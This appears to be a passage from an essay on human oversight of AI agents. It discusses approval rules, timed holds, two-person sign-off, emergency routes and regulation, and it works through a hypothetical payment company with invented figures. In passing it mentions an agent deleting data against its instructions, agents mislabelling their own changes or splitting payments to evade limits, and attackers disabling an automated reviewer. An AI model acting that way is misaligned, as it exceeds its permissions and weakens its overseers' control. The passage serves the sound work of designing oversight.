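The limit on scope would have prohibited the PocketOS deletion, but Crane's instructions to his agent already prohibited it. Training a model to follow a rule may well work better than putting the rule in its instructions, but a company still needs a separate system that refuses unauthorised commands. The code would make the model less likely to look for a way around that system.

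Rosenbacke and colleagues approve of the shutdown rule but note that it doesn't specify who controls the switch or who decides to use it. The same question arises about authorisation, because requiring a model to request approval before expanding its scope protects nobody if the person responsible approves every request without checking it.

### What Amazon did and did not require

In March 2026, news outlets reported that Amazon had introduced a sign-off rule after a series of failures on its shopping site. Junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted code change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relayed the claim from the Financial Times.

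Amazon denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It said that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company told Fortune (2026) that junior engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. A day later, Fortune (2026) reported that, according to the Financial Times, an internal document had originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, and that someone had removed the reference before the meeting. That is evidence that some people at Amazon suspected AI, but it does not establish that the sign-off rule existed or justify citing it as company policy.

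A different measure has better support. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon covering 335 of the systems that most directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before it went live. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the measures were meant to add "controlled friction" while the company built longer-term safeguards.

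This rule depends on a system's importance, which is a better basis for review than whether a person or an AI wrote the code. A rule limited to AI-written code would not have covered the wiki incident, in which a person made the mistake. Two reviewers might also have missed the mistake if both had trusted the same outdated page.

Senior reviewers also need time to review. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* objected that the reported sign-off rule would add work for a much smaller staff, because Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 employees since October 2025. The same objection applies to the two reviews in the reset, though not all of those laid off were engineers.

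### Transactions between different companies' agents

A company can make its own agent wait, but a mandatory delay on transactions between agents has to bind both sides. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, distinguishes three cases that help show who could impose such a delay: agents that one organisation controls, agents from several organisations that share a set of rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority.

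Suppose agents buy cloud computing for their owners in an online marketplace, and the cheapest offers sell out within seconds. An agent that waits ten minutes before each purchase will lose those offers to agents that do not wait. The marketplace can avoid this by holding every purchase for ten minutes before making it final, so that any owner can cancel a mistaken order and no buyer loses its place. It has to reserve the capacity for the buyer during the hold, and also limit cancellations so that agents cannot reserve everything and decide later.

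No operator can impose such a delay on the open internet. Banks and payment networks could hold certain payments, since the money has to pass through them. Holding them would protect the payer from a wrong transfer, but not from other harmful actions by the agents, such as exchanging confidential data.

### When approvals pile up

Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription* criticises a consultancy's advice to set up at least seven bodies to oversee a company's use of AI, including a governance committee, an ethics committee and a team to protect its reputation. If each can block a project, they form "a veto chain where any single objection halts progress". The article also warns of free riding among the committees, of the kind Rogers saw at his university.

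Arithmetic supports the complaint. If each of seven committees approves 90 per cent of good projects, and they decide independently, only 48 per cent of good projects pass all seven. If the committees meet monthly on unrelated dates, a project that goes to them one after another waits an average of three and a half months in total for meetings. If they meet quarterly, the average wait is ten and a half months.

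The argument is strongest against general committees that all ask whether a project is acceptable, and much weaker against a rule requiring two people to verify the recipient of a large payment. The article itself accepts that deliberate friction may suit health care and financial services, if someone has thought about why it is there.

Frimpong (2026) claims in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* that more regulation can leave organisations with less control over their AI systems. Frimpong describes four ways this could happen: authority spreads across departments, companies set up committees that look responsible but have no power, control passes to outside suppliers, and people who are unsure of their authority hesitate to act. In a bank that uses AI for lending, for example, the technology, compliance, legal and data teams may each oversee part of the system while nobody has clear authority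 to switch it off.

The mechanisms are plausible, but Frimpong proposes them for future research and does not test them. Testing them would be difficult because companies with complicated AI systems probably have more committees and less control, even if the committees don't cause the loss of control. A fair test would compare similar companies before and after a new requirement and measure how long each takes to stop a faulty system in a drill.

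To remedy slow intervention, Frimpong recommends "concentrated veto authority", clear routes for raising problems, and direct access to technical information. He is mainly concerned about delays in stopping things, and a rule can make an action hard to start without making it hard to stop. Suppose seven people oversee an agent, and each has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a fault on a given day, independently of the others. If any one of them can stop the agent, the chance that someone will do so that day is 52 per cent. If all seven must notice the fault before the agent stops, the chance is one in ten million.

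### Keeping someone who can refuse

A required signature can be worthwhile even if it catches few mistakes. In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Michael Livermore argues that liberal democracies depend on officials who can object, demand reasons and slow down orders they oppose. If software carries out the orders, a government no longer needs those officials' cooperation. He discusses Albania's plan to have an AI system choose the winners of all government supply contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year. He thinks the plan may be defensible because corruption is a serious problem there, but warns that it removes a way for local officials to respond to their communities.

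Better AI does not resolve this argument, because the argument is about power. If the orders were tyrannical, a perfectly accurate system that carried out every one would be the most dangerous. Developers could train models to refuse some orders, but the same developers, or a government with authority over them, could change that training. Rules against models resisting correction make such changes easier, although there are good safety reasons for those rules. The remaining check is people who can refuse the cooperation the system needs.

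Livermore thinks human approval is a safeguard only when the people giving it have colleagues to argue with and enough standing to refuse. "Isolated workers in cubicles clicking 'approve'" would, in his view, keep only formal control. But the ability to refuse also gives a single official power over the public, and corruption depends on the same power. The case for keeping human approval is therefore stronger for arrests or military force than for ordering office supplies.

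The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring the consent of Congress for major uses of AI by the US government. This would add a veto player to a few large decisions rather than thousands of small ones, so approval fatigue would be less of a problem. But a divided Congress could block a useful system or fail to agree on changing a harmful one it had already approved, which is the risk Tsebelis describes.

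Rosenbacke and colleagues are more concerned with who is accountable for the result. They propose that every consequential decision about an AI system have a named person responsible for it and a record, made beforehand, of who challenged it and what they said. They would also give each AI agent a named owner, a stated purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date, so that forgotten agents don't keep running. In a 2026 survey for a company that sells control tools, 82 per cent of organisations had found agents that nobody had approved, a figure Rosenbacke and colleagues treat as rough.

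Responsibility can make people too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients, and the FDA had a similar incentive before 1992. They would therefore judge a decision by what its owner knew at the time and how she responded to any warnings, rather than by its outcome. They also want people to be able to object without fear of punishment, as Toyota workers can when they stop the production line.

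A named person must also have few enough decisions to examine each one. Suppose someone reviews 96 of the payment company's changes a day for 230 days a year, and 1 per cent of them are harmful. Even if she catches 80 per cent of those, she will approve about 44 harmful changes a year. Holding her responsible for all of them would be unfair and would not help her review changes any faster. Users approve 97 per cent of their coding agent's requests, so a name beside each approval would mostly show who clicked, not whether that person had examined the request.

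### Sorting a thousand changes

The payment company can avoid this by sending different changes through different checks. The figures below are invented, but they add up to the same 1,000 changes a day, 10 of them harmful.

| Kind of change | Changes a day | Harmful ones a day | Loss from each | Can the company undo it? | Average time to find a fault | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
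| Wording, layout and internal reports | 800 | 7 | $500 | Yes | 2 hours | $10 an hour |
| Settings of the live payment service | 150 | 2 | $20,000 | Mostly | 2 hours | $300 an hour |
| Deleting data and closing accounts | 40 | 0.8 | $100,000 | Only before the final step | 10 hours | $2 an hour |
| Large payments to new recipients | 10 | 0.2 | $500,000 | No | 200 hours | $100 an hour |

**Changes to wording, layout and internal reports** can go ahead at once if they are easy to undo. Reviewing all 800 daily changes at five minutes each would take about 67 hours. At $60 an hour that costs $4,000, while the seven harmful changes together cost only $3,500, so review would lose money even if it caught all seven. Skipping review relies on the undo function working, so the company should test it regularly and group related changes so that one command reverses them all.

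**Changes to the settings of the live payment service** can do too much damage to go unchecked, but waiting is expensive, and with these figures the formula gives a best wait of zero. An automated reviewer can check a change in seconds. If it performs like the early version of Anthropic's auto mode, it will miss 17 per cent of the harmful changes and block 0.4 per cent of the good ones, which means about two blocked changes a day, most of them harmful. The company can require two people to release a blocked change, so that no single employee can overrule the reviewer.

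**Deletions and account closures** suit a timed hold. Waiting does very little harm, and the formula gives a best wait of about 45 hours, which the company can round up to 48. The company should take the data offline or suspend the account immediately, tell the affected customer, and carry out the final step two days later. During that time, a named employee reviews each case and can cancel the action without anyone else's approval. If one harmful change in ten has a fault that nobody would notice, the hold catches about 89 per cent of harmful changes.

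**Large payments to new recipients** need sign-off from two people. A wrong payment is hard to spot and impossible to undo, and the formula again gives a best wait of zero because faults take so long to surface. The approvers should therefore look at different evidence. One can compare the payment with the original contract and invoice. The other can call the recipient on a number the company already had, without seeing the AI agent's explanation. If each catches 80 per cent of harmful payments and both miss the same one in ten, together they miss about 11 per cent. The second signature saves almost $9,000 a day and is worth keeping unless wrongly refusing a good payment costs more than about $19,000.

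| Check | Changes that reach a person each day | Harmful changes that take effect each day | Daily loss without the check | Daily loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act and allow undo | 0 | 7 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Automated review | 2 | 0.5 | $40,000 | $10,500 |
| 48-hour hold | 40 | 0.09 | $80,000 | $8,600 |
| Two approvals | 10 | 0.02 | $100,000 | $11,100 |
| Total | 52 | 7.6 | $223,500 | $33,700 |

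About one change in 20 goes to a person for review, and losses fall by 85 per cent. Most of the harmful changes still take effect, but these do little damage and are easy to reverse.

The company should also have someone check 20 randomly chosen changes a day from the 950 in the two classes that people don't normally see, and plant five harmful changes among the holds to test whether anyone notices. If a sign-off takes each approver 15 minutes and everything else takes five, the total is about 11.5 hours of work a day, compared with 83 hours for reading every change once. Three people sharing the work would each look at about 30 cases a day, well below the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers blocked hardly any dangerous commands.

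The results depend heavily on how many harmful payments the approvers catch. If each approver caught only 13.6 per cent of them, as those testers did with dangerous commands, two independent approvers would let through three-quarters of the harmful payments. The daily loss from payments would be about $75,000 instead of $11,100.

Losses also depend on how accurately the payment system sorts changes. If it misclassified one large payment in ten as a change of wording and let it go ahead, losses from large payments would rise by about 80 per cent. The agent must not classify its own changes, because an agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy will classify them wrongly. The payment system can instead sort changes by facts it can check itself, such as the command type, the amount, the recipient and whether a recent backup exists. Any change it cannot classify should go to a person.

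The rules also need to limit totals, because an agent could split a $500,000 payment into 100 payments of $5,000, or make thousands of individually harmless changes in a minute. Knight Capital's losses came from millions of small trades. A company can automatically stop its agent when the number of changes it makes or the amount of money it sends in an hour goes far beyond the usual range.

### If nobody answers

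If nobody answers an AI agent's request to make a large payment, the company should treat the request as refused. A request can expire after 24 hours, so that nobody approves it after circumstances have changed, and the agent can then submit a new one. The company should count expired requests together with refusals, so that it notices if good payments are lapsing in the queue.

When a timed hold ends, the action normally goes ahead, but only if somebody has looked at the case. If the named employee has not opened it within 24 hours, it can pass to a deputy. If neither has opened it after 48 hours, the hold continues and their manager gets a message. This still differs from sign-off because the employee doesn't have to approve anything. If the company instead let unopened cases go ahead, the employee failed to open one in ten, and nobody else noticed the faults in those cases, the daily loss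 from this class would rise from $8,600 to about $15,700.

If the automated reviewer breaks down, changes to the payment service should wait while the system alerts an on-call engineer. Letting them through unreviewed would give an attacker a reason to crash the reviewer. Each waiting change would cost the company $300 an hour, so it would want a spare reviewer ready, preferably one built on a different model.

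### Emergencies

In an emergency, someone may need to stop the agent or make a change sooner than the rules allow. Any employee who sees a problem should be able to pause the agent or cancel a held change without asking anyone. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a stop that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact", so the company should practise stopping the agent, for example once a month.

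Skipping a check in an emergency needs tighter limits. Two people on call, one from engineering and one from finance, could together release an urgent repair, and either one alone could pause payments or restore an earlier version. Neither should be able to use the emergency route to send money to a new recipient, delete data or change the emergency rules. Beanstalk's emergency procedure had no such limit. The agent may report an emergency but must not be able to declare one.

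The two people should write down their reason before they act, even if only in a sentence. On the next working day, someone who was not involved and does not report to either of them should read it and check what happened. The reviewer should ask whether the danger was real, given the information they had, and whether they released more than necessary. If the reviewer concludes that they misused the route, the company has to be willing to take it away from them.

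The company should also track how often people use the emergency route, because an exception can become the usual procedure, as parliamentary urgency has in New Zealand. If engineers need the route for the same kind of repair every week, the normal check is too slow for that repair, and the company should move the repair to another class. If they use the route mostly on Friday afternoons, they are probably avoiding the wait.

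### Competitors who skip the wait

The payment company's checks reduce its daily losses by almost $190,000. They cost about $690 a day in staff time and $3,840 in delays, and people wrongly refuse about three good changes a day. A competitor that skipped all the checks would save about $4,500 a day but lose far more, so a company that checks its agents may have less reason to fear losing business to one that does not.

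This changes if other people bear the losses. When a wrong payment takes money that customers never get back, the company itself may lose very little. Leaving aside the refused changes, skipping the checks becomes profitable once the company bears less than about 2.4 per cent of the damage. Making companies compensate their customers would then improve safety as much as requiring the checks, and would let each company find cheaper checks. Compensation would not be enough where the damage is more than a company could pay.

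Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that companies developing the most advanced models can slow only their own work, so a developer that waits may lose its lead without making the world safer. They propose that developers begin with steps that do not require anyone to slow down. Each would publish who has the power to stop a model, how long the model took to build, and how long an independent team took to check it. Outsiders could then at least see if checking was falling further behind building.

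Publication alone doesn't stop any action, and a developer can make its numbers look better by starting the clock late. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want publication to be followed by contracts that let an outside supervisor halt certain actions, and eventually by laws. A law can solve the competition problem within its territory. The AI Act, for example, applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they are based, so a foreign competitor cannot avoid the two-person rule there.

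However, lawmakers feel the same pressure. The 2026 amendments postponed the two-person rule by 16 months, and *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), presented them as a "decisive step towards a more competitive European Union".
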